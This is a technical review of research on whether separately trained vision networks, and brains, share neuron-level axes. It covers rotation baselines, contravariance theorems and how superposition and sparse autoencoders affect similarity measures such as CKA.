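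Some rotations can improve a match, so the test doesn't guarantee that the score will fall. In the example networks, A has separate neurons for fur and curves, while B's neurons mix the two. Rotating B by 45 degrees in the right direction would raise the score from 0.71 to 1.

Khosla and Williams ran the test on an early and a late convolutional layer. In both layers, two ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10 matched significantly better on their original axes, and the score declined steadily as the rotation grew. The same happened when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, which has a different architecture, and when they compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. So a quirk of one architecture or one set of labels can't fully explain the result. They present these results as curves and describe the bases as similar "though obviously not identical".

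### How large the effect is

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, measured the effect in larger networks. They trained two copies of each of four convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-100, and did the same on ImageNet, starting the copies from different random weights. For each channel, they recorded the value at the center of its feature map. They then found the best one-to-one pairing of channels between the copies in each layer, before and after randomly rotating one copy's activations, and averaged the scores over five splits of the images.

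| Network | Training images | Score on neuron axes | Score after rotation | Advantage of neuron axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.69 | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.83 | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.28 to 0.77 | 0.24 to 0.66 | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 2% to 35% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
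| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

Each range gives the lowest and highest values across a network's layers, so the ends of neighboring ranges may come from different layers. Kapoor and colleagues call the last column a drop, but a score can't drop by 202%, so the percentages must be relative to the rotated score. On that reading, the neurons of one ResNet18 layer matched three times as well before the rotation as after it. In other layers the neurons matched a few percent better before the rotation, and in at least one the rotated axes matched slightly better.

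Some layers still scored above 0.6 after rotation, which is surprisingly high because randomly rotating uncorrelated neurons leaves only weak correlations. The likely reason is that neurons in a real layer are strongly correlated. If overall brightness accounts for most of the variation in a layer, nearly every weighted sum of its neurons tracks brightness, so almost any pairing of sums will score well. A raw matching score of 0.75 may therefore reflect shared geometry more than shared neurons, and only the gap between the raw and rotated scores is evidence about the axes.

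The effect also appears in networks trained without labels. Kapoor and colleagues trained two ResNet50s with MoCo, which learns from images alone, and rotation lowered the networks' average matching score by about 15%.

In two copies of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, however, the scores before and after rotation were statistically indistinguishable in every layer. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network differ fundamentally, with convolutional networks converging on shared axes and transformers not. The comparison doesn't support so broad a claim, because they compared channels in the convolutional networks but, in the transformers, each layer's representation of the class token, an extra position that gathers information from the whole image. The coordinates of that representation belong to the residual stream, whose axes there is little reason to expect to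 agree. *Features of SAEs are universal* likewise attributes a mismatch between separately trained transformers to a rotation of the residual stream. A fair test would match the units of the transformers' MLP layers.

Even in convolutional networks, the best rotation aligned two copies considerably better than the best pairing did, and allowing any linear map added little more. Most of what one network's layer shares with another's therefore appears only after the axes are rotated.

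### When the agreement appears and where it breaks down

Kapoor and colleagues also followed pairs of networks through the first ten epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Most of the networks' eventual alignment appeared within the first epoch, well before their accuracy leveled off. The earliest layers changed little, and in some cases grew less alike. They found the same pattern when they compared each stage of training with a finished network. They conclude that shared images and architecture drive most of the convergence, and that the final solution to the task contributes much less.

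These measurements use Procrustes alignment, which ignores rotations, so they show only when the geometry converges. Finding out whether the axes also line up in the first epoch, or only later as the networks refine their features, would require computing a matching score during training.

The same caution applies to tests on unfamiliar images. Kapoor and colleagues showed ImageNet classifiers 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, inverted colors and photographs with added noise. In early layers, two separately trained copies of a network agreed about as well as on ordinary photographs. In later layers they agreed less, and they agreed least on the sets they classified worst.

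A fur detector and a dog-body detector respond together on most photographs, but a sketch of a dog can separate them. A pair of neurons that still matched on sketches and silhouettes would therefore be better evidence of a shared concept than a pair that matched only on photographs.

### Shared axes in brains

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the search for common axes to recordings from several brain systems. They found that axes were consistent across people, across artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints.

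Finding the brain's special axes for faces or food in a network to which neither matters would be evidence against the explanation that brains have these axes because faces and food matter to people. The 2025 account supports the existence of shared axes, but it is a conference abstract without effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much of a representation they cover.

Khosla and Williams had earlier used soft matching to compare four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who viewed 1,000 photographs. When they predicted the scans from weighted sums of a network's neurons, the ranking of the three high-level visual pathways was much the same for every classifier. But with soft matching, the classifiers resembled the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, more than the other two, and convolutional networks resembled it more than transformers did. In *A Case for Sparse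 Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, Prince (2024) found in a case study of faces and scenes that the usual predictions from weighted sums don't distinguish aligned axes from misaligned ones. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes similar worries that linear regression is too flexible to identify the right mechanism.

Brain scans reveal little about single neurons, however, because a scanner measures voxels, small blocks of tissue that each pool the activity of many neurons. When Kapoor and colleagues compared brain scans from pairs of people, soft matching scored nearly as high as the best rotation. They inferred from this small gap, without a rotated baseline, that voxels are already aligned across people. Their inference also concerns how responses are laid out across the cortex, which could be the same in two people whose individual neurons differ.

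### Wider networks do not match better

In an infinitely wide network, the randomness of the starting weights averages out, so two such networks must have the same neurons up to reordering. Brown and colleagues tested whether wide networks come close to this limit. They trained pairs of ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 at widths up to 32 times the original, found the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total covariance in each layer, and averaged the result over layers. The score stayed nearly flat as the width grew.

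Findings by Brown and colleagues undercut the argument for the neuron view that is based on merging networks. Merging two networks after reordering their neurons raises the error less in wider networks, which suggests that wide networks share their neurons. But Brown and colleagues found that the rise in error also shrinks with width when the neurons aren't reordered, and when a trained network is averaged with a random one scaled to the same size. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights, and when two networks are merged, the weights of one can act as noise in the other.

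At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did. If training led networks to the same neurons, the trained networks should have matched better. Brown and colleagues take the result as evidence against convergence at the level of neurons.

The axes agreed more closely when two networks shared their early layers. The researchers trained one network, copied its first few blocks of layers into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. With only two blocks frozen, the matching score rose significantly, both in ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The networks also became more interchangeable, since feeding one network's early activations directly into the other's later layers caused less error.

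Two blocks are probably enough because both architectures have a residual stream that carries the early layers' coordinates forward. Later layers read from these coordinates and add to them, so training may favor keeping the same axes. The experiment suggests that many different sets of axes would work for the task, and that small early differences help determine which set a network learns. Fixing the early blocks is an easy way to get several networks with comparable neurons, but those networks are then no longer separately trained.

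### Two baselines for one score

Two trained networks can match better than they would if one were rotated, yet worse than two untrained networks. In an invented example, two untrained networks have a matching score of 0.50 whether or not one is rotated. After training, they score 0.40, and rotating one lowers the score to 0.25. Training has made the neurons less alike overall, as Brown and colleagues found, and made the remaining likeness depend on the axes, as Khosla and Williams found.

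A plausible explanation for this pattern is that an untrained layer does little more than pass on coarse properties of the image. Kapoor and colleagues note that even untrained early layers compute nearly linear functions of their input, which makes them easy to align. If most neurons follow brightness and contrast, almost any pairing gives high correlations. Training adds responses to features such as fur, wheels and lettering, which spread the variation over many more dimensions. A neuron is then less likely to match another well by chance.

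The rotated copy is the better baseline for the question about axes, because it changes only the axes and keeps the geometry of both networks fixed. The untrained baseline changes the geometry too. It's still useful because it shows that a high matching score doesn't by itself prove that two networks *learned* anything in common.

A score above the rotated baseline can still be low. Several layers in Kapoor and colleagues' networks scored below 0.3 on the neuron axes, and at a correlation of 0.3 a neuron accounts for 9% of its partner's variance. If the networks shared a basis, the score would be near 1, or at least near the score after the best rotation. One could report where the neuron axes fall between a random rotation and the best one. If the score is 0.25 after a random rotation, 0.40 on the neuron axes and 0.80 after the best rotation, the neuron axes cover 0.15 of the 0.55 gap, or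 about 27%.

An average also hides how the agreement is distributed. A score of 0.40 could come from a layer in which two fifths of the neurons have perfect partners and the rest have none, or from one in which every neuron has a mediocre partner. The first case would be more encouraging to a researcher looking for shared detectors. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues found matched neurons across very different models, which suggests that at least a few good pairs exist, so publishing the whole distribution of correlations would be more informative than publishing its mean.

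### Why a hard task might force the axes to match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that agree in a loose sense must also agree neuron by neuron. The title refers to the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more any two solutions resemble each other.

They call two layers *weakly aligned* if an affine map (weighted sums of the neurons plus constants) turns the first network's values into the second's for every image without collapsing any dimension. The layers are *strongly aligned* if each neuron in one is a rescaled copy of a neuron in the other, possibly with its sign flipped. Both definitions use the values before ReLU. As before, a neuron is *used* if its value crosses zero on the task's images and affects the next layer.

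The main theorem is that if two ReLU networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used neuron in the earlier layer must have a strongly aligned partner in the other network.

The reason is that ReLU's output has a kink at zero, so the next layer's values change slope wherever a used neuron crosses zero. Take networks A and B again, and consider images in which the amount of curves stays at 1 while the amount of fur rises from −2 to 2:

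- In A, the fur neuron crosses zero when fur is 0, so the next layer's values can have a kink there.
- In B, the neurons carry (fur + curves)/√2 and (fur − curves)/√2. They cross zero when fur is −1 and when fur is 1, so the next layer's values have kinks at those two points and nowhere else.

An affine map can stretch and add up the values in B's next layer, but it can't create a kink at 0. The next layers of A and B therefore can't be weakly aligned, even though the two networks are exact rotations of each other one layer earlier. The theorem is the contrapositive, that if the next layers are weakly aligned, the kinks have to be in the same places, and so do the axes.

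The theorem also gives a lower bound on the share of a layer's neurons that match. If the layer has *d* neurons and any network of that architecture must use at least *m* of them to do the task to a given accuracy, the share is at least *m*/*d*. For a task that needs 128 used neurons in a layer of 512, the share is at least a quarter.

Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi prove an approximate version. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the typical errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and let *w* measure the size of the weights between the layers in the second network. The number of neurons that match to a chosen accuracy is at least

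*m* − ((*w*ω₁ + ω₂)/κ)².

If the combined error in the numerator is ten times κ, up to 100 of the *m* neurons may fail to match. The constant κ depends on the chosen accuracy and the set of networks considered. The theorem's proof shows that κ is positive but not how large it is, so the errors of two trained networks aren't enough to calculate how many neurons should match.

### From the last layer back to the first

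The theorem assumes that adjacent layers are weakly aligned. A further result, which Yamins and Nayebi call *zippering*, derives this alignment from agreement at the end of the network. The name comes from an experiment by Thobani and colleagues on AlexNet-like networks trained from different random weights. Weighted sums of one network's neurons predicted the other's neurons well before each activation function, much less well just after it, and well again by the next layer, so a plot of the prediction scores looks like the teeth of a zipper.

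Yamins and Nayebi take the drops as a sign that the networks make real use of their ReLUs. If two layers with different axes remained perfectly aligned after ReLU, the ReLUs could not have been doing anything. The experiment shows how weak alignment appears and disappears, but it didn't test whether individual neurons match.

The proof works backward from a layer where two networks agree. Suppose that the layer before it is *minimal*, which roughly means that none of its neurons is redundant. There is then generally only one way to build the later layer's values out of ReLU outputs, so the neurons of the earlier layer have to match too. The same step can then be repeated one layer further back. There are exceptions, such as groups of layers that together leave their input unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in minimal networks the remaining exceptions are so rare that weights drawn at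 random would almost certainly avoid them.

Errors can grow on the way back. If a mismatch can at most double at each of *k* layers, and the final layers differ by an error *e*, the share of neurons that match to accuracy θ is at least

1 − *e*² · 4^*k* / ((1 − θ)² *d*).

With 512 neurons, an accuracy of 0.9 and five layers, the bound is above zero only if *e* is below about 0.07. For a deep network, it may well be zero or below, which would make it uninformative.

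If all the conditions held, the neuron view and the geometry view would largely agree. Yamins and Nayebi show that near-perfect linear CKA implies a good fit by rotation and rescaling, which is a form of weak alignment. Weak alignment at adjacent layers then implies matching axes. But matching axes need not produce a perfect soft matching score, because the theorems do not account for how many copies of a neuron each network has.

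### Whether real networks meet the conditions

Trained networks depart from these conditions in ways that could explain why their neurons match only in part.

One way trained networks depart from the theorem's assumptions is that they aren't exactly weakly aligned. Chen and Bonner found that most dimensions of a trained network's activations are unique to that network, and an affine map can't supply a dimension that the other network lacks. The theorem also links inexact alignment to low matching scores. In a ReLU network, most neurons probably cross zero on some images and have some influence on the next layer, so most of them count as used. If most of them still have no partner, the adjacent layers can't be exactly weakly aligned. Low matching scores are thus compatible with the theorem, but they mean that its premise fails for the networks people train.

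Minimality is also doubtful, because networks usually have many more neurons than their task requires. Widening a network can't raise *m*, since the extra neurons can stay unused, so in a network 32 times as wide, the guaranteed share of matching neurons is at most 1/32 of what it was. The theorems don't imply that extra width should bring the axes together, so the flat curve that Brown and colleagues measured is not surprising.

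Training might also steer networks toward the rare exceptions, which would not arise with random weights. Yamins and Nayebi say the assumptions that most need checking are minimality and that training does not have this effect.

The measurements by Kapoor and colleagues offer evidence both for and against contravariance. In all four designs, the advantage of the neuron axes was larger after training on ImageNet than after training on CIFAR-100. Contravariance predicts this because ImageNet is the harder task, although its photographs are also larger and more varied. Kapoor and colleagues argue against contravariance because the networks converge within the first epoch, long before they have solved anything. This is some evidence against the idea that the task creates the weak alignment, but it doesn't affect the step from weak alignment to matching axes, which holds however the alignment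 came about.

In transformers, the theorems apply to MLP units and attention heads but not to the coordinates of the residual stream, so they are consistent with the absence of shared axes in ViT-B/16's class token.

### When the shared axis is a mixture

A matching score measures how similarly neurons respond, regardless of what they respond to. If two separately trained copies of network B each have one neuron that carries the sum of fur and curves and another that carries the difference, their matching score is 1, and rotating one network's axes by a few degrees lowers it. The two networks pass every test of a convergent basis, even though neither has a fur neuron or a curve neuron.

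Networks could arrive at the same mixture because it is useful for the task. Suppose a task requires telling lorries, which are smooth and straight-edged, from animals, which are furry or rounded or both. The useful boundary lies at some level of fur *plus* curves, and a single ReLU neuron can draw it by adding the two. Every network that solves the task efficiently might have that neuron. The kink argument explains why the boundary would be in the same place each time, but it gives no reason to expect people to have a word for what lies on either side. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars might recur in other networks in the same way.

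Khosla and Williams say that most hidden units are not, as far as they can tell, semantically meaningful, and they regard it as a strength of soft matching that it needs no labels. Needing no labels is an advantage for measuring convergence, but to support the claim that networks share concepts, someone still has to check what the matched neurons respond to.

The coherence ratings that Dravid, Bahri and colleagues collected suggest that shared neurons tend to represent nameable concepts. But this is only a tendency across neurons, so a high correlation between two particular neurons isn't enough to tell whether they represent a nameable concept or a mixture.

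## How superposition lowers the measured similarity of networks

A network with more features than neurons has to mix its features, and two networks may mix the same features differently, which gives them different *superposition arrangements*. The networks can therefore share every concept without having any neurons in common. Two networks can also share a neuron that represents a mixture rather than a nameable concept. A low similarity score could mean that the networks have different features, or only that they arrange the same features differently.

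Take the earlier layer with two neurons and three features, and call it network C. A dog produces the activations (1, 0), lettering produces (0, 1), and a car produces (0.71, 0.71). In network D, a dog again produces (1, 0), but a car produces (0, 1) and lettering produces (0.71, 0.71). If the three features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the neurons correlate as follows:

| | D's first neuron (dog + 0.71 lettering) | D's second neuron (car + 0.71 lettering) |
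|---|---|---|
| C's first neuron (dog + 0.71 car) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| C's second neuron (lettering + 0.71 car) | 0.47 | 0.94 |

The best pairing gives a matching score of 0.80. Networks A and B also had a low matching score, but they differed only by a rotation, so their geometry was identical. C and D have different geometries, since a dog and a car are 0.77 apart in C and 1.41 apart in D. Even the best linear prediction of D's neurons from C's explains only 72% of their variance. Yet if each image contains only one of the three things, a method that looks for sparse directions can find the same three features in both networks, and these match perfectly.

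### Why the matching score depends on the mixing

Longon and colleagues derive the effect on neuron matching for any number of features. Let *Z* have a row for each image and a column for each feature. Both networks mix the same features, so their activations are

*Y*ₐ = *ZA*ₐ and *Y*_b = *ZA*_b.

Each column of a mixing matrix *A* lists the weights that one neuron gives to the features. Assume that the features are uncorrelated and scaled so that *Z*ᵀ*Z* is the identity matrix, and that every column of *A* has length 1. Then

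*Y*ₐᵀ*Y*_b = *A*ₐᵀ*Z*ᵀ*ZA*_b = *A*ₐᵀ*A*_b.

The left side contains the correlation between each neuron of one network and each neuron of the other. The features no longer appear on the right side, so the matching score depends only on the two mixing matrices. The correlation between two neurons is the dot product of their lists of weights.

The 1/√*n* rule comes from scaling each neuron's column to length 1. A neuron that mixes *n* features equally must then give each a weight of 1/√*n*, which is also its correlation with a neuron that carries only one of them. The correlation is 0.58 for three features and 0.32 for ten.

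Both networks may also mix features but group them differently. In another example from Longon and colleagues, one network pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. With equal weights, two neurons that share one feature correlate at 0.5.

That low score may be accurate. If features 1 and 2 affect only one neuron of the first network, and affect it equally, they produce the same activations there, so nothing that reads those activations could tell them apart. As Liu and colleagues argue, a network that can't separate two features should count as really different from one that can. Superposition makes a score misleading only if the features are still recoverable.

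### When recovered features match perfectly

Longon and colleagues use a result from *compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to show when matching the recovered features gives a score of 1. The conditions are:

1. Each image activates at most *K* features.
2. Each mixing matrix has the *restricted isometry property*, meaning that it roughly preserves the length of every sparse list of features *z*. For some δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, (1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*zA*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖².
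3. The recovery method is exact, so it always finds the sparse features that produced the activations.

The usual form of the theorem requires the second condition to hold for lists with up to 2*K* active features, because two images with *K* features each can differ in 2*K* features, and the mixing must not bring them too close together. Under these conditions, both networks yield the same *Z*, up to the order and sign of its columns.

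A random mixing matrix very probably meets the second condition if the number of neurons is at least some constant times *K* ln(*n*/*K*), where *n* is the number of features and *K* is the number active at a time. With 1,000 features and 16 active at a time, *K* ln(*n*/*K*) is about 66. The constant isn't known exactly, but a layer can hold far more recoverable features than it has neurons.

The third condition is the hardest to meet in practice. A sparse autoencoder computes its code with one matrix multiplication and a cutoff, which only approximates an exact search for the sparsest explanation. It also has to learn the feature directions, whereas the theorem assumes the mixing matrix is known.

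### Toy models with known features

To test whether training produces different arrangements, Longon and colleagues built models whose features they knew. Each data point had 64 features, each of which was zero 90% of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The models had to reconstruct all 64 features after compressing them into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and the loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. They trained two models of each size, starting from different random weights.

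They then took the features that both models in a pair represented well and compared how each model spread them across its neurons. Almost every neuron's best match had a correlation below 0.5, so the two models arranged the same features differently.

Longon and colleagues next trained a separate TopK autoencoder on each model, with 64 latents to match the 64 features. The latents tracked the true features better than the neurons did at every model size. Replacing neurons with latents raised the soft matching score sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons, but lowered it for the pair with 8. The researchers suspect that the smallest models had too few features in common. The models with 32 neurons represented nearly all the features, and their latents came close to a perfect score. Errors in the autoencoders may explain the remaining gap.

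Latents are more numerous and sparser than neurons, and either property could affect the score on its own. As a control, Longon and colleagues matched the latents of an autoencoder with random weights to the trained latents of the other model. This check is sensible but easy to pass, because random directions seldom line up with learned ones. A harder control would use autoencoders trained on two models that had learned different features.

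### ResNet50 and ViT-B/16

The same test gave less uniform results on image classifiers. Longon and colleagues used pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of ViT-B/16s, trained on ImageNet starting from different random weights. They trained an autoencoder on a middle layer and a deep layer of each network, then computed soft matching scores on 50,000 validation images.

| Network | Middle layer | Deep layer |
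|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Latents matched worse than neurons | Latents matched better |
| ViT-B/16 | Latents matched better | Latents matched better, by a larger margin |

Longon and colleagues explain the pattern by depth. Deeper layers represent more complex features, which are sparser and therefore easier to store in superposition. In the middle layer of ResNet50, the features may already be fairly separate, so the autoencoders' errors outweigh the benefit of separating them further. This is plausible, but they had no independent measure of how much superposition each layer contains, so the explanation could fit almost any mixture of gains and losses.

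The gains needn't come from superposition either. Even with enough neurons for every feature, latents would match better than neurons if two networks had the same sparse features on rotated axes, as A and B do. This is especially plausible for ViT-B/16, because Longon and colleagues used the output of its MLP blocks. The network adds that output to the residual stream, so the two share coordinates, which separately trained networks have little reason to have in common. For ResNet50, they used channels just before a ReLU, where the neuron axes are privileged, so the gain in its deep layer is better evidence of superposition.

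They acknowledge that they can't inspect the arrangement of features in a real network, and that an autoencoder might build new representations instead of untangling existing ones. But they trained the autoencoders separately, so the training could not have rewarded agreement between the networks.

### When predictions between latents get worse

Linear regression is more flexible than matching because it can combine many neurons to predict one, but superposition still limits it. If C's two neurons carry only two combinations of the three features, no weighted sum of those neurons can reproduce a combination outside their span.

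Recovering the features of just one network should solve this problem. Suppose an autoencoder recovers *Z* from the first network. The second network's activations are *ZA*_b, so a linear regression only has to learn the weights in *A*_b. Consistent with this, Longon and colleagues found that in both the toy models and the image classifiers, the first network's latents generally predicted the second network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did.

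They also used latents to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. For the person whose results they present in detail, using latents instead of neurons improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16. The results for three other people were similar.

However, predicting one network's latents from the other's mostly worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. Latents gave better predictions only in the toy models with 32 neurons. If both autoencoders had recovered the same features, each latent should have had a nearly perfect predictor in the other network.

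Longon and colleagues suggest that the errors of two autoencoders add up and that the extra latents introduce redundant dimensions. They argue that matching scores can still improve because neurons match so poorly to begin with. Another possible reason is that the two tests have different targets. A neuron's activation may largely follow common, high-variance properties of the image, which are easy to predict, whereas a latent may respond to something rare. The result makes it hard to use a gain in matching score to estimate how many features two networks share, because latents may match better than neurons and still represent those shared features poorly.

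### How mixing changes the geometry

Liu and colleagues prove that RSA and linear CKA depend on how features are arranged in superposition, even though both measures are unaffected by rotations.

They write a network's response to one image as *y* = *Az*, with *n* features and *m* neurons. The *Gram matrix* *G* = *A*ᵀ*A* is an *n* by *n* table of dot products between feature directions. Its diagonal shows how strongly the network represents each feature, and the other entries show how much each pair of features overlaps. The derivation has three steps:

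1. The similarity of images *i* and *j* in one network is *y*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ = *z*ᵢᵀ*Gz*ⱼ.
2. To compare networks *a* and *b*, multiply their similarities for the same pair of images, which gives *z*ᵢᵀ*G*ₐ*z*ⱼ*z*ⱼᵀ*G*_b*z*ᵢ. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, averaging over many images *j* turns *z*ⱼ*z*ⱼᵀ into the identity matrix. Averaging over *i* then leaves Tr(*G*ₐ*G*_b), the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables.
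3. Divide by the same quantity for each network compared with itself.

The result is

similarity ≈ Tr(*G*ₐ*G*_b) / √(Tr(*G*ₐ²) Tr(*G*_b²)).

This holds for linear CKA and for a version of RSA that correlates the dot products of image pairs. The features affect both scores only through the way each network mixes them.

A rotation *Q* has no effect because (*QA*)ᵀ(*QA*) = *A*ᵀ*A*. But with fewer neurons than features, some feature directions must overlap, and which ones overlap can differ between networks. In C, cars overlap with both dogs and lettering, while in D, lettering overlaps with both dogs and cars, so the networks share only the overlap between cars and lettering. The three diagonal entries contribute 3 to the numerator and the shared overlap contributes 1, while comparing either network with itself gives 5. The CKA is therefore 4/5, or 0.8, even though the features are identical.

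### Why random mixing gives about *m*/*n*

The formula gives a simple answer if each network chooses its mixing weights independently and at random. Tr(*G*ₐ*G*_b) equals the sum of squared dot products between the weight lists of neurons in the two networks. There are *m*² pairs of neurons, and if the weights have mean 0 and variance 1, each pair contributes *n* on average. Comparing a network with itself gives a much larger sum, because every neuron then also meets its own copy, which contributes about *n*². For weights that follow a bell curve, the ratio of the averages is

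*m*²*n* / (*mn*(*m* + *n* + 1)) = *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1).

When features greatly outnumber neurons, the CKA is about *m*/*n*, the number of neurons divided by the number of features. Two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons each would have a CKA of about 0.09. The best linear prediction of one network from the other would explain about 10% of the variance.

Liu and colleagues checked the theory by simulating pairs of networks with 1,000 shared features, of which between 2 and 64 were active at once. They generated 200 pairs of random mixing matrices for each setting. RSA, CKA and linear regression all gave steadily lower scores as the number of neurons fell, and the scores closely followed the formulas.

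Scores remained low even where the features should have been recoverable. With 16 active features, the formula predicts a CKA of 0.06 for 66 neurons and only 0.25 for five times as many.

Part of this reduction comes from the random weights, which stretch some directions and shrink others. CKA counts this as a difference, so the formula gives about 0.5 even with 1,000 neurons for 1,000 features, where there is no superposition. If each network's neurons were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the average score would be exactly *m*/*n*, which is 1 when there are as many neurons as features.

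A defender of the geometry view could reply that the low score is correct, because CKA measures how well linear readouts of two networks agree, and superposition makes those readouts differ. In the example with 100 neurons, a linear readout of a single feature would pick up interference from all the other features.

The next layer of a network can also read features nonlinearly. Two random directions in a space of 100 neurons typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.1. If 16 features of equal strength are active, their combined interference with another feature is typically about 0.4, compared with 1 for that feature's own signal. A ReLU with a suitable threshold can remove much of this interference. Whether a low CKA reflects a real difference therefore depends on how the networks use their features, which CKA doesn't measure.

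Liu and colleagues suggest that superposition may help explain why similarity scores tend to rise with model size, since larger models don't have to compress their features as much. Gröger and colleagues found that much of the rise in CKA came from chance similarity between wide layers. Both explanations can hold, because chance raises CKA when there are too few images, while superposition lowers it regardless of the number of images.

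Gröger and colleagues also found that nearest neighbors agreed across models more reliably than distances did. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with superposition, reasoning that linear mixing is continuous and so preserves local neighborhoods. That reasoning is incomplete, because continuous mixing can also bring dissimilar images close together. In network C, a dog next to lettering produces the same activations as a strong car, so the two become nearest neighbors. Liu and colleagues leave a formal analysis of neighborhood measures to future work.

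### Sharing fewer features and scoring higher

Superposition can lower some similarity scores more than others. Liu and colleagues show that this can reverse the ranking of network pairs by how much they share, so researchers who compare scores may be wrong about which pair shares more.

They simulated networks with 1,000 features each and varied the number that both networks had. One network always had enough neurons for the features to be recoverable in principle, while the other had between a third as many and the same number. For random mixing, the earlier calculation extends to partial overlap. If the networks have *m*ₐ and *m*_b neurons and *l* features each, and share a fraction *u* of those features, then

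CKA ≈ *u* √(*m*ₐ*m*_b / ((*m*ₐ + *l* + 1)(*m*_b + *l* + 1))).

One of the simulated settings has about 50 active features per network. The formula gives these scores:

| Features in common | Neurons in first network | Neurons in second network | Predicted CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 0.31 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 450 | 150 | 0.20 |

The pair of networks that shares 70% of its features scores slightly higher than the pair that shares all of them but whose second network is smaller. Liu and colleagues found such reversals at every level of sparsity they simulated.

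When the numbers of neurons and features stayed the same, CKA rose with the number of shared features. Comparing equally wide layers is therefore safer than comparing a small network with a large one. But equal width doesn't guarantee equal compression, because one layer may hold many more features than another, and nobody knows how many features a real layer holds.

### The test on DINO and CLIP

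Liu and colleagues also applied sparse autoencoders to layers of DINO and CLIP. They used 630 pairs of layers and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The alignment score was the correlation between linear predictions and their targets on the test photographs.

If different arrangements hide shared features, latents should give higher scores than neurons. However, the design favors higher scores for latents even without superposition.

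For each pair of layers, Liu and colleagues trained the two autoencoders jointly. The latents from each layer had to reconstruct both that layer's activations and the other layer's. The loss was

*L* = Σᵢⱼ MSE(*y*ᵢ, *D*ᵢ TopK(*E*ⱼ*y*ⱼ)),

where *i* and *j* each run over the two layers, MSE is the mean squared error, and *E* and *D* are the encoders and decoders. When *i* and *j* differ, this term trains the latents of one layer to predict the activations of the other, which is close to what the alignment score rewards. A paper on language models, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), describes the same problem. It notes that a joint reconstruction loss gives the training a built-in preference for shared features over exclusive ones.

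The autoencoders also had twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, so a linear prediction from latents can use twice as many inputs. More importantly, TopK makes each latent a nonlinear function of the neurons, so a weighted sum of latents can express relationships that no weighted sum of neurons can. Testing on new photographs guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage.

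Controls could separate these explanations. An untrained autoencoder of the same size would show how much the extra nonlinear inputs help. An autoencoder with as many latents as neurons would remove the difference in number, and separately trained autoencoders would show how much of the agreement comes from joint training. The paper's appendix describes the held-out photographs but none of these controls. Longon and colleagues used separately trained autoencoders and a random control, so their matching results are better evidence, although they cover far fewer layers.

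*SharedSAE* (2026), a study of language models, uses a control that researchers could adapt to vision networks. It compares a joint dictionary, shared by several models, with dictionaries trained separately for each model. It matches each latent in one separate dictionary to the most correlated latent in another, even if several latents end up with the same match. This rule favors the separate dictionaries, since no one-to-one pairing could give higher correlations. If the joint dictionary still agrees much better across networks, joint training has probably contributed to the agreement.

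A low score for separately trained dictionaries would be ambiguous, because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that even autoencoders trained on the same model learn partly different features.

The choice of layers also makes the test less informative about separate networks. There are 630 ways to choose two layers from 36, which is consistent with 24 sets of activations from CLIP and 12 from DINO. If Liu and colleagues used every combination, only 288 pairs compared DINO with CLIP, and the other 342 compared two layers of the same network.

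### How unrelated real arrangements are

Both theories assume that activations are linear mixtures of features. This is only approximately true after an activation function, including in the toy models, whose neurons apply ReLU. The theories also assume superposition. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for it as ample, but Liu and colleagues regard its extent across architectures and brain regions as an open question. These sources are not independent, since Klindt co-wrote all three papers on superposition discussed here, and Longon and Khosla co-wrote two of them.

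The assumption that features are uncorrelated and vary equally is less realistic. Features such as fur and dog heads often occur together, which can raise a similarity score while superposition lowers it. A few features that vary much more than the rest can also dominate CKA and keep it high, even if the networks arrange thousands of weaker features differently. The *m*/*n* result shows how large the effect of superposition can be, but researchers can't use it to correct a measured score.

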